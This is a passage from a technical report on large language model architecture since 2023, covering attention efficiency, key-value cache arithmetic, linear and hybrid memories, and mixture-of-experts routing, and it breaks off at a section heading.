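# Recent changes in large language model architecture: what they enable and what they imply for the course of AI

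## The parts of a language model, and what counts as architecture

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage and outputs a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Nearly all such models use a basic design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

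Since 2023 developers have changed that design in several ways. They have greatly reduced the computation needed on long texts for attention, the part that relates each token to the text before it. They have built models that leave most of the network unused for any given token, and some recent models send each token through the same layers more than once. Models became far more capable over the same years, but the design changes may explain only part of this, because the models also grew, their training data improved and developers found new ways to train them. How much of the progress came from design affects how fast AI is likely to keep improving. The design changes also affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning, because some of the new designs do more computation before the model produces any text.

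The changes may not amount to much. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes how similar GPT-2 (2019) looks to the leading open models of 2024 and 2025, and asks whether developers are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". To answer that, we need to know what those foundations are.

### One token's path through a transformer

Suppose the text so far is "I really like" and the model has to predict the next token. Follow the token "like".

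The model first replaces the token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which it looks up in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This vector, called the token's embedding, is the same wherever "like" occurs, so it does not yet contain any information about the words around it.

The vector then passes through a stack of transformer blocks, also called layers. Each block contains an attention step and a feed-forward network. In the attention step the model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "like" with the keys for "I", "really" and "like" itself, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those proportions. For token *i*, with *j* running over *i* and every token before it:

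output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*,*j*) · *v*(*j*), where *a*(*i*,*j*) = softmax of *q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d*ₖ

Here *d*ₖ is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. A model does this several times in parallel, with different matrices, and combines the results. Attention is the only step in the block that moves information from one token to another.

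The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately. It lengthens the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the original length (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). In the classic design, these networks hold most of a block's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, an arrangement called a residual connection. A normalization step, which rescales the numbers to a steady range, keeps the sums from drifting as they pass through dozens of blocks. In the most common layout, one block therefore does this to a vector *z*:

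*z* ← *z* + Attention(Norm(*z*))

*z* ← *z* + FeedForward(Norm(*z*))

*VISIT* (2023), a paper on interpreting transformers, describes the running total as a residual stream that every block reads from and writes to. Because the blocks read and write the same format, a designer can insert a different kind of block, or run the same block twice, without rebuilding the rest.

After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A well-trained model gives "chocolate" a fairly high probability.

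Architecture is the fixed plan of these computations. It specifies which operations a token goes through, in what order, and what information each one can use. It does not include the model's size, its training data or how its developers train it.

### Compute, memory and loss

Almost all of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices that multiply a token's vector, and each entry is used in one multiplication and one addition. The usual rule of thumb is therefore that processing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. A classic transformer uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts, whose layers hold many feed-forward networks and use only a few at a time, uses a small fraction. DeepSeek V3, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters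 but, as Raschka notes, uses only 37 billion per token. It therefore performs roughly 74 billion operations per token, compared with 1.3 trillion if it used every parameter.

The rule leaves out the comparisons between queries and keys, whose number grows with the length of the text. A classic block with vectors of length *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, 4*d*² in attention and 8*d*² in the feed-forward network, so the rule gives 24*d*² operations per token. Comparing a token with *n* earlier ones and averaging their values adds about 4*nd*. The two amounts are equal when *n* is 6*d*, or about 25,000 tokens for a vector length of 4,096. Beyond that length, the comparing and averaging take more operations than the rule counts for the whole block, which is why so much design work has gone into attention.

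Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Training compute is therefore about 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A model with 37 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model.

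The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the model writes, so it stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache takes more memory as the text grows, and the amount per token varies widely between designs. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026 that uses full attention in all 52 layers and stores 208 KiB per token. At its maximum length of 524,288 tokens, a single conversation would take 104 GiB. The gallery also lists a much larger model from September 2026, with 552 billion parameters in its main stack, that stores 3.125 KiB per token in the part of the cache that grows. The same text would add under 2 GiB.

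Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 and a probability of one quarter contributes 1.39, so lower is better. The loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. OpenAI puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 on its current test set, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. Such numbers are hard to compare between developers because models split text into tokens differently, and Taylor and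 McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that this alone produces systematic differences in the score.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), regards loss as the best guide to the whole field. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. There is evidence that loss leaves out a good deal. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared the pretraining loss of 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At equal loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was about half the overall pace (uncertainty range 35% to 75%).

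### Five sources of improvement

A new model may beat an old one because of its architecture, its scale, its data, its training recipe or the software around it. Announcements and press coverage often don't distinguish between these causes.

Scale means more parameters, more training text, or both, and so more compute. Adding more blocks of the same kind or widening the vectors counts as scale, while replacing one kind of attention with another counts as architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and parameters (the podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots). Under a power law, cutting loss by a given percentage always takes the same multiple of compute. The distinction between scale and architecture is less clear for some designs. A mixture of experts stores more parameters than it uses for each token, and a looped transformer repeats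 some of its blocks, which adds computation without adding parameters.

Data covers the quality and mixture of the training text as well as its amount. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to include.

The training recipe is everything else developers do to set the parameters, including their choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters step by step. Much of the recipe now applies after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes the successful behavior more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Few measurements can separate the effect of the choice of data from the effect of the rest of the recipe, so "training recipe"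 in its broad sense includes both.

The software around the model, often called a harness, controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what carries over from one step to the next. It can greatly affect a model's performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra got 62.7% with a standard harness, which carries forward notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests, a difference of about 37 points. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. With that harness for both models, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

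DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, is the clearest case of new training on an unchanged architecture. Raschka describes it as built on the V3 architecture from the month before. Both models have the same 61-block design, so R1's advantage at reasoning came from training. Similarly, in September 2026 the company Fireworks further trained Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to write shorter chains of thought. Raschka lists the new model with the same architecture as Kimi K3.

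Architecture still affects how much reasoning is practical. Every token in a chain of thought passes through every layer and then takes up memory in the cache. For a model with V3's active parameters, a chain of 30,000 tokens requires over 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, not counting the attention comparisons. Reinforcement learning multiplies this computation because the model has to generate many chains to learn from. DeepSeek had given V3 sparse experts and a compressed key-value cache before it trained R1, and both reduced the resources needed for long reasoning.

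### Three routes from design to capability

A new design might let a model compute something that an older design could not. A transformer with 61 blocks performs a fixed number of steps on each token, however hard the problem. Some tasks need many steps in strict order, such as following a ball under one of several cups through a hundred swaps. If the steps outnumber the blocks, the model needs a shortcut or must write down intermediate results, because each token it writes allows another pass through the blocks. Serial depth, as used here, is the number of sequential steps a model can perform before it has to write something readable. Designs that increase it could allow harder reasoning, but they could also move reasoning out of the text that people can check.

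A new design can also reach a lower loss with the same training compute, without necessarily giving the model new kinds of abilities. Researchers express this as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old design's training compute would have to increase to match the new one. If the old design needs 3 × 10²² operations to reach a loss that the new one reaches with 10²², the gain is 3. A laboratory with enough money could therefore get the same result from the old design by buying more compute.

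Finally, a design can make it practical to process long texts or reason at length. Attention that takes less compute helps when a model has to read a large body of code or think for 100,000 tokens, but it may not improve the answer to a short question and may even make it slightly worse. This benefit barely shows up in pretraining loss on ordinary passages, so some of the progress that Ivanov found at fixed loss could be due to architecture after all, though his data can't show whether it is.

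### Why credit is hard to assign

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, rarely publish their designs. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long, but its section on data and training takes up only about one page, according to its table of contents.

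Laboratories also change many things at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which is probably accurate but doesn't separate their effects. The problem remains even with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which are unusually well documented. In OLMo 2, the institute moved the normalization steps and also added a second kind of normalization. Raschka observes that the published comparison shows the two changes together, so readers can't tell how much the first contributed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, received both further training and a new form of attention in 24 of its layers.

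No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these obstacles, so this report uses several. After explaining the new designs, it turns to proofs, which can establish that one design computes something another cannot, but only for idealized models. Next are training experiments at equal compute, which isolate a single change, usually at small scale. Comparisons of successive open models that differ in one main part are closer to real use but less controlled. The report then covers historical estimates, which try to divide years of past progress among its causes, and loss curves and capability scores from 2022 to 2026, which show whether the pace changed when the designs did. It uses GPT-6 Astra, whose hidden reasoning observers disagree about, to test how much outsiders can infer about an unpublished model. The expectations of researchers and forecasters come last because they depend on all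 the other evidence.

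## How attention was made cheaper

To see why attention is expensive, stack the queries, keys and values of a text of *T* tokens into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, with one row per token. The previous section's formula for one attention head (one of the several that run in parallel in each layer) then becomes

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

for all tokens at once, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. The product *QK*ᵀ has a row and a column for every token, which makes *T*² scores, and the mask leaves about half of them. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore requires about 500,000 scores in every head of every layer. A text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion.

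A model computes attention in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens in the prompt in parallel. During decoding, it writes one token at a time. The work for each new token is proportional to the length of the text so far, so the total still grows with the square of the text's length. For each new token, the chip must also fetch the stored keys and values from memory, so a large cache slows decoding as well as taking up memory.

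### The arithmetic of the cache

For each token, an ordinary key-value cache takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions and 2 bytes per number stores 245,760 bytes, or about 246 KB, per token. A million tokens take 246 GB. A service that ran a hundred such conversations at once would need almost 25 terabytes of fast memory. If only one layer in four keeps a cache, the million tokens take about 61 GB.

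*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its September 2026 model, describes three ways to shrink the cache: make each entry smaller, store fewer entries for a given length of text, and have fewer layers store their own entries. The reductions multiply, so halving all three quantities leaves the cache at an eighth of its original size. Storing each number in fewer bits shrinks it further.

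Most cache-saving methods reduce memory use and data transfer, but only some also reduce attention's quadratic computation, according to a survey of language model designs led by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, as reported in NetEase's article *下一代语言模型架構走向何方* (2026).

### Smaller entries

In the original transformer, every head has its own queries, keys and values. With 64 such heads, the 60-layer model above would store nearly 2 MB per token. It has only 8 key-value heads because it uses grouped-query attention, the most common way to shrink the cache, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, so 64 query heads in groups of eight need an eighth of the cache. Each query head still computes its own scores, so the number of comparisons does not change.

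Grouped-query attention remains common. Meta's 816-billion-parameter model from October 2026 uses it, according to Raschka's gallery. In *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, Raschka says it has remained in use because it is robust and easy to implement and train.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, keeps a compressed version of the keys and values instead. The model multiplies a token's vector *h* by a narrow matrix to get a short latent vector *c*, and further matrices can expand *c* into keys and values for every head:

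*c* = *W*_down *h*,  *k* = *W*_key *c*,  *v* = *W*_value *c*

The cache stores only *c* and a small extra key, shared by all heads, that encodes the token's position. Since *q* · (*W*_key *c*) equals (*W*_keyᵀ *q*) · *c*, the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored latent, without rebuilding the keys.

A coding model that Moonshot AI released in June 2026 as a successor to Kimi K2.6 uses latent attention in all 61 layers and stores 68.6 KiB per token. This is 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 2,048 for eight ordinary key-value heads of 128 dimensions. Latent attention does not reduce the number of comparisons between tokens, however. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) notes that it narrows each stored entry, but the work still grows with the length of the text. Latent attention may also be worth using only in large models. Raschka's colleagues told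 him that grouped-query attention seems to work better below about 100 billion parameters, and the developer Sarvam chose it for a 30-billion-parameter model but used latent attention for a 105-billion-parameter one.

### Fewer positions to consult

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent *w* tokens. This reduces the layer's work from about *T*² to *T* × *w*, and its cache stops growing once the window is full. Developers usually combine windowed layers with some full-attention layers. Google's Gemma 2 alternated the two kinds and used a window of 4,096 tokens, whereas Gemma 3 had five windowed layers for every full one and a window of 1,024. In the 60-layer example, Gemma 3's pattern would leave ten full layers, whose caches would take 41 GB for a million tokens, and the fifty windowed layers would add only 0.2 GB in total. The open Marin project's base model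 from November 2026 has 36 windowed layers and 12 full ones, with a window of 2,048 tokens.

A window assumes that recent text matters most. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which first appeared in an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2 in September 2025, learns which earlier tokens to consult. A small extra component, the indexer, gives every earlier token *s* a score for the current token *t*:

*I*(*t*,*s*) = Σⱼ *w*(*t*,*j*) · ReLU(*q*ᴵ(*t*,*j*) · *k*ᴵ(*s*))

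*j* runs over the indexer's own heads, *q*ᴵ and *k*ᴵ are its short queries and keys, *w* is a weight that the model computes from the current token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The model keeps the 2,048 positions with the highest scores and applies ordinary attention only to those. The main attention therefore reads one position in 64 at 131,072 tokens, and one in 512 at a little over a million.

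The indexer needs its own training signal because the usual training method can't adjust it through a hard choice of the top 2,048 tokens. As *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, DeepSeek started from a finished model with full attention and froze everything except the new indexer. For 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens, the indexer learned to match the pattern of the main attention, summed over all heads. DeepSeek then turned the selection on and trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps and 944 billion tokens so the other layers could adapt. By September 2026, DeepSeek had dropped the full-attention warm-up. It trained V4.1 Flash with sparse attention from scratch, on sequences of 64,000 tokens.

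The main attention now takes computation proportional to *T* × 2,048, but the indexer still scores every earlier token, so its computation grows with the square of the length. Each of the indexer's comparisons takes much less computation, because it has few heads and uses 8-bit arithmetic. Even so, *IndexCache* (2026) notes that scoring every token again in every layer becomes a significant share of attention's computation on long texts, and proposes that layers reuse each other's selections. A 744-billion-parameter GLM model from June 2026 does this, reusing each full set of indexer results in three further layers.

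Learned selection also keeps every earlier token in the cache, because any of them might be useful later, and it makes the cache larger. When Moonshot AI converted 24 layers of Kimi K3 to sparse attention to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The whole increase comes from storing one indexer key of 128 numbers in each of those layers.

### Merging tokens and sharing between layers

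DeepSeek V4, released as a preview in April 2026, shortens the cache by merging neighboring tokens. Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, contrasts this with latent attention, which stores less for each token but still keeps one entry per token. V4 alternates between two kinds of layer, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

In compressed sparse attention, every four tokens produce one entry of 512 numbers. The entry is a weighted average, with separate learned weights for each channel. The average also includes the previous four tokens, so each entry draws on eight tokens and overlaps with its neighbor. An indexer then selects the best 512 entries in the smaller V4 Flash, or 1,024 in V4 Pro.

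Heavily compressed attention turns every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves few enough entries for the model to read all of them. At 1,048,576 tokens, a layer of this kind has 8,192 entries, while a layer of the first kind has 262,144 to choose from.

Both kinds of layer also read a window of the last 128 tokens uncompressed. A token can't use the compressed entry for its own group until the group is complete, because that entry would include information about later tokens. Without the window, it couldn't read the earlier tokens in that group. V4 Flash has 21 layers of the first kind, 20 of the second and two that use only the window.

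V4 Pro would store 9.62 KiB per token at 16 bits per number, but DeepSeek stores most of the numbers in 8 bits. It says the resulting cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size of an ordinary cache with eight key-value heads. That would reduce the 246 GB in the example to about 5 GB.

V4.1 Flash adds savings by reusing results across layers. Google's small Gemma 4 E2B uses the simplest form of this idea. The first 15 of its 35 layers compute keys and values, and the other 20 reuse those of an earlier layer. Each layer still computes its own queries, so layers that share keys and values can attend to different tokens. In V4.1 Flash, some layers compute their own compressed entries and their own selection of which entries to attend to. Others reuse the entries but make a new selection, and the rest reuse both.

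The model also splits its 40 layers into two halves. The upper half's caches come directly from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens skip the upper layers, which nearly halves prefill computation. In the upper half, the first selecting layer scans the whole text and picks 2,048 blocks of eight positions, and later layers search only those 16,384 positions.

V4.1 Flash keeps its main cache in 4-bit numbers and stores 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 GB for a million tokens. (The figure in Raschka's gallery is higher, at 3.125 KiB per token, because it is calculated with 16 bits per number.) DeepSeek calculates that increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter, after adjusting for the lower precision of some operations.

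All these designs still process every token of the text. A separate approach uses another network to compress the text into a shorter form before the main model reads it. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) describes this approach as largely compatible with these designs.

### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention gets rid of the growing cache. If a model leaves out the softmax, the output for a token with query *q* is a plain sum over earlier tokens, and the sum can be regrouped:

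Σⱼ (*q* · *k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ = (Σⱼ *v*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ) *q* = *S q*

Each term *v*ⱼ*k*ⱼᵀ is a matrix that contains every product of a number in the value with a number in the key. The model can add these matrices into a running sum, *S*, and discard the keys and values. For each token, it updates *S* once and reads from it by multiplying it by the query. For a head with 128-dimensional keys and values, *S* has 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. The size of *S* and the work per token stay the same even after a million tokens.

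The idea is older than the transformer. The survey that NetEase describes traces the additive update to Schmidhuber's "fast weight programmers" of 1991.

Plain addition can't replace a value already in memory. Suppose the memory holds the value 5 under some key, and the text later gives the value 3 for the same key. Addition makes the memory return 8, which is neither value. The delta rule first reads the stored 5, then adds the difference between the new value and the old one, −2, so the memory returns 3.

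The gated delta rule, from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), also lets old content fade. For each token it does two things:

*S*′ = *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁

*S*ₜ = *S*′ + *β*ₜ (*v*ₜ − *S*′*k*ₜ) *k*ₜᵀ

The model computes *α* and *β*, both usually between 0 and 1, from the current token. *α* controls how much of the memory is kept, and *β* controls how strongly the new value replaces the old one. If the key has length 1, the updated memory returns *β* times the new value plus (1 − *β*) times what it would have returned for that key before the replacement, so *β* = 1 replaces the old value completely.

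This update is exactly one step of gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks. Treat *S* as a tiny model that should output *v*ₜ when its input is *k*ₜ, and measure its error as

*ℓ*(*S*) = ½ ‖*S k*ₜ − *v*ₜ‖²

The gradient of this error with respect to *S* is (*S k*ₜ − *v*ₜ)*k*ₜᵀ. A step of size *β*ₜ against the gradient, starting from *S*′, gives

*S*′ − *β*ₜ (*S*′*k*ₜ − *v*ₜ) *k*ₜᵀ

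which is the second line of the rule. A layer of this kind therefore trains a small memory as it reads, with each token as one training example. The model's ordinary parameters stay fixed and only determine which keys, values and step sizes the memory receives.

The gated delta rule belongs to a family of similar updates:

| Design | Update for each token | How old content leaves the memory |
|---|---|---|
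| Plain linear attention | *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | It never does |
| Mamba-2 | *S*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ | Everything fades at one rate |
| DeltaNet | The gated delta rule with *α* = 1 | New values replace old ones under the same key |
| Gated DeltaNet | The gated delta rule | Both fading and replacement |
| Kimi Delta Attention | The gated delta rule with a separate *α* for each key channel | Replacement, with different fading rates for different channels |

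Mamba-2 comes from state-space models, which describe a system through a hidden state that changes over time. Its inventors used different terms from linear attention, but the survey shows that the main linear designs share a common form. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI uses in its recent models, has separate fading rates, so it can forget some kinds of information quickly and hold on to others. If all the rates are equal, it becomes Gated DeltaNet. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that Kimi Delta Attention still has only one *β* to control the strength of each write.

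Titans, which Google researchers proposed at the end of 2024, extends the idea of a memory that learns. Its memory can be a small neural network with more than one layer instead of a matrix. As the model reads, it adjusts that network's weights by gradient descent, using momentum from earlier steps and a decay that serves the same purpose as *α*. This network can store more complicated relationships than a single matrix, but each update takes more computation.

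To train a model whose memory changes with every token, software divides the text into chunks. It processes the tokens within a chunk together as large matrix products and passes only the memory from one chunk to the next. This is faster than going token by token, computing each state from the one before. *Gated Delta Networks* extended an algorithm of this type to the gated rule, which made the rule practical on current chips.

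### Hybrid models

Most developers who use these memories also keep some attention layers. Raschka considers the ratio between the two kinds of layer more informative than the label "hybrid", and it varies considerably. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers, six attention layers and 23 layers that contain only sparse experts, for a total of 52. NVIDIA counts the experts as separate layers, but they don't move information between tokens. Of the layers that do, about one in five uses attention. An August 2026 version with a million-token context stores 6 KiB per token.

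Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeats a group of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. The 397-billion-parameter version has 60 layers, so 15 of them are attention layers with a growing cache. Alibaba first tried this layout in a separate model, Qwen3-Next. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, sees Qwen3.5 as a sign that the hybrid layout is now part of Alibaba's main line of models.

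Kimi K3 has 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 latent attention layers. Ant Group went further with a 560-billion-parameter Ling model from October 2026, which has 63 Kimi Delta Attention layers and only nine other attention layers.

In the second half of 2026, several developers also made the remaining attention layers sparse, as in Kimi K3.1 Pro and an August GLM model with 34 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 11 sparse ones. In November, *Youtu-VL 2.0* combined a fixed-size memory with attention to 2,048 selected positions. Its developers used full attention for most of training and switched to selection only when they extended the context to 256,000 tokens. Texts shorter than 2,048 tokens still get full attention.

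Developers have not settled on one layout, though. MiniMax returned from linear to full attention for a time, and its October 2026 model uses sparse attention in all 60 layers. Many other new models have no linear-attention layers and use sliding-window attention instead.

The main designs produce different savings when applied to the same 60-layer example. The figures assume 16-bit numbers and a text of a million tokens.

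| Design | Cache | Earlier entries that attention reads for one new token |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate key-value heads | 1,966 GB | 1 million in every layer |
| 8 shared key-value heads | 246 GB | 1 million in every layer |
| Latent attention, 576 numbers per entry | 69 GB | 1 million in every layer |
| Latent attention with learned selection | 84 GB | 2,048 in every layer, after the indexer has scored 1 million |
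| 8 shared heads, with a 1,024-token window in five layers out of six | 41 GB | 1 million in 10 layers and 1,024 in 50 |
| Compression as in DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 GB | About 1,150 in half the layers and 7,900 in the other half |
| 8 shared heads in one layer out of four, linear attention elsewhere | 61 GB | 1 million in 15 layers and none in 45 |
| Latent attention in one layer out of four, linear attention elsewhere | 17 GB | 1 million in 15 layers and none in 45 |

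### What each design gives up in exact recall

Suppose a server log of 500,000 tokens contains a 20-character access key near the beginning, and a user asks for it at the end. With full attention and separate heads, each token of the access key still has its own entry in every layer, and the model can search for it directly when processing the question.

Grouped-query and latent attention also keep an entry for every token, so distance alone does not make the access key harder to find, but each entry holds less information. In grouped-query attention, query heads that share a key must match against the same stored features. Raschka notes that quality suffers more noticeably when all heads share a single set of keys and values. Latent attention has to fit the information that all heads use about a token into the same short vector.

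In a model with sliding windows, the windowed layers can't read the start of the log directly. They can pass information along in stages, since a token 1,000 places back already carries information from tokens before it. But fifty layers with a window of 1,024 could relay it across at most about 51,000 tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* cites earlier work that found that the effective reach of such stacks is much shorter than the theoretical one. The full-attention layers therefore have to find the access key.

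Learned selection keeps the exact entries but may fail to pick them. If the indexer ranks the access key below the top 2,048 positions, that layer can't read it. Even a perfect indexer can't select every position needed for a question that depends on more than 2,048 of them, such as the total of a figure that appears on every line. Layers that make separate selections can make up for each other's misses, but sharing a selection weakens this protection. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, sharing a single selection across the whole network limits performance.

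DeepSeek V4 loses detail about individual tokens even when the selection works. If the access key takes up ten tokens, the layers that merge four tokens at a time spread it over several overlapping averages, and the model has to reconstruct the exact characters from those. In the layers that merge 128 tokens, the whole key may share a single entry with more than a hundred other tokens. That entry may be enough to show that the passage contains an access key, but it is poorly suited to preserving the exact characters.

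A more basic difficulty with linear attention is that the model must choose what to keep in a fixed-size memory before the question arrives, whereas a cache keeps everything, so the model can pick out what matters afterward. A head with 128-dimensional keys can keep at most 128 of them fully separate. Beyond that, reading one value also brings in parts of others. Proofs about fixed-size memory make this limit precise. Stored information can also fade. If *α* averaged 0.9999 over the rest of the log, practically nothing of the access key would remain. To preserve the access key, the model would have to hold *α* almost exactly at 1 and avoid overwriting the stored key for nearly half a million tokens.

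Developers retain some attention layers in hybrids because those layers keep exact entries, but, as Raschka points out, this does not undo the compression in the layers between them. Hybrids also have fewer attention layers in which to carry out a search that takes several steps. To find an access key from a user's name, when the log links the name to an account number and the number to the key, a model may need two attention layers in the right order, and Nemotron 3 Nano has only six. Kimi K3.1 Pro can look up distant tokens directly in only 24 of its 93 layers, and in each of those only at the positions that its indexer selects.

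## Sparse experts, repeated layers and other changes to the stack

More efficient attention leaves the feed-forward networks unchanged, and these hold most of a classic model's parameters and perform most of its computation on short texts. Mixtures of experts use only a small share of those parameters for each token, while looped transformers use the same ones repeatedly.

### How a router chooses experts

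In a mixture-of-experts layer, many small feed-forward networks, the experts, replace the single large one. A router, usually just one learned matrix, gives every expert a score *s*(*e*) for the token's vector *z*. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores:

output = Σ *g*(*e*) · FFNₑ(*z*), where *g*(*e*) = *s*(*e*) / (sum of the selected experts' scores)

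The sum runs over the selected experts. Many designs also include one or two shared experts that process every token, so the others don't each have to learn the processing common to all tokens. The router selects experts separately for every token in every layer. Any specialization among the experts develops during training rather than being assigned in advance.

DeepSeek V3.2 has 256 routed experts in each expert layer and runs eight of them, plus one shared expert. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose eight from 256, which is one argument for many small experts over a few large ones. Nine experts out of 257 would be 3.5% of the total. The model's active share is higher, at 5.5% (37 billion of 671 billion parameters, as in V3), because every token also uses the attention matrices, the output layer and the ordinary feed-forward networks in the first three blocks. A token therefore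 needs about 5.5% of the matrix computation it would need in a dense model of the same size, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token. (Some descriptions of V3.2 give a total of 685 billion, which includes a 14-billion-parameter module for predicting extra tokens.)

The model saves computation but not memory. Any expert might be needed for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to be in memory, which takes 671 GB at 8 bits each. A busy server also uses most of the experts at each step. If it processes 100 tokens from different conversations together, and the tokens are routed independently and evenly, about 96% of the experts in a layer will receive at least one token. The chips then have to read nearly all the weights, though only once for all 100 tokens.

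The idle parameters improve the model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture of experts on the same 262 billion tokens. Both used 3.8 billion parameters per token, but the mixture of experts had 26.7 billion in total. It solved 58.4% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 35.5% for the dense model.

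Nearly all large open models now use sparse experts. Every 2026 model in Raschka's gallery with more than 100 billion parameters does, and the share of parameters that are active, where the gallery gives it, runs from 2.9% to 11.5%. The largest dense model from that year has 33 billion parameters. Kimi K3 runs 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token. NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model from October shrinks each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 before it reaches the routed experts. Each expert then needs less computation, so the model can run 22 of its 512. Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter model from November mixes 768 real experts with 128 "identity" experts that return their input unchanged, so tokens routed to identity experts get less computation.

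### Keeping the experts evenly used

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so its scores rise and it receives still more, while others learn almost nothing. Uneven use also wastes hardware, because the experts are on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

The older remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. A common version is proportional to

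*N* · Σ *f*(*e*) · *P*(*e*)

where *N* is the number of experts, *f*(*e*) is the fraction of tokens that expert *e* receives and *P*(*e*) is the average probability the router gives it. The sum comes to 1 when use is perfectly even and approaches *N* when every token goes to the same expert. The drawback is that training then adjusts the parameters partly for evenness, which may conflict with better prediction.

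DeepSeek V3 largely replaced the penalty with an adjustable bias *b*(*e*) for each expert, an approach *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) credits it with pioneering. The router selects experts by *s*(*e*) + *b*(*e*) but still weights their outputs by *s*(*e*) alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which also accepts images, has separate biases for text and image tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that balancing only the combined load could hide an imbalance in one type of token.

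### A lookup table for common phrases

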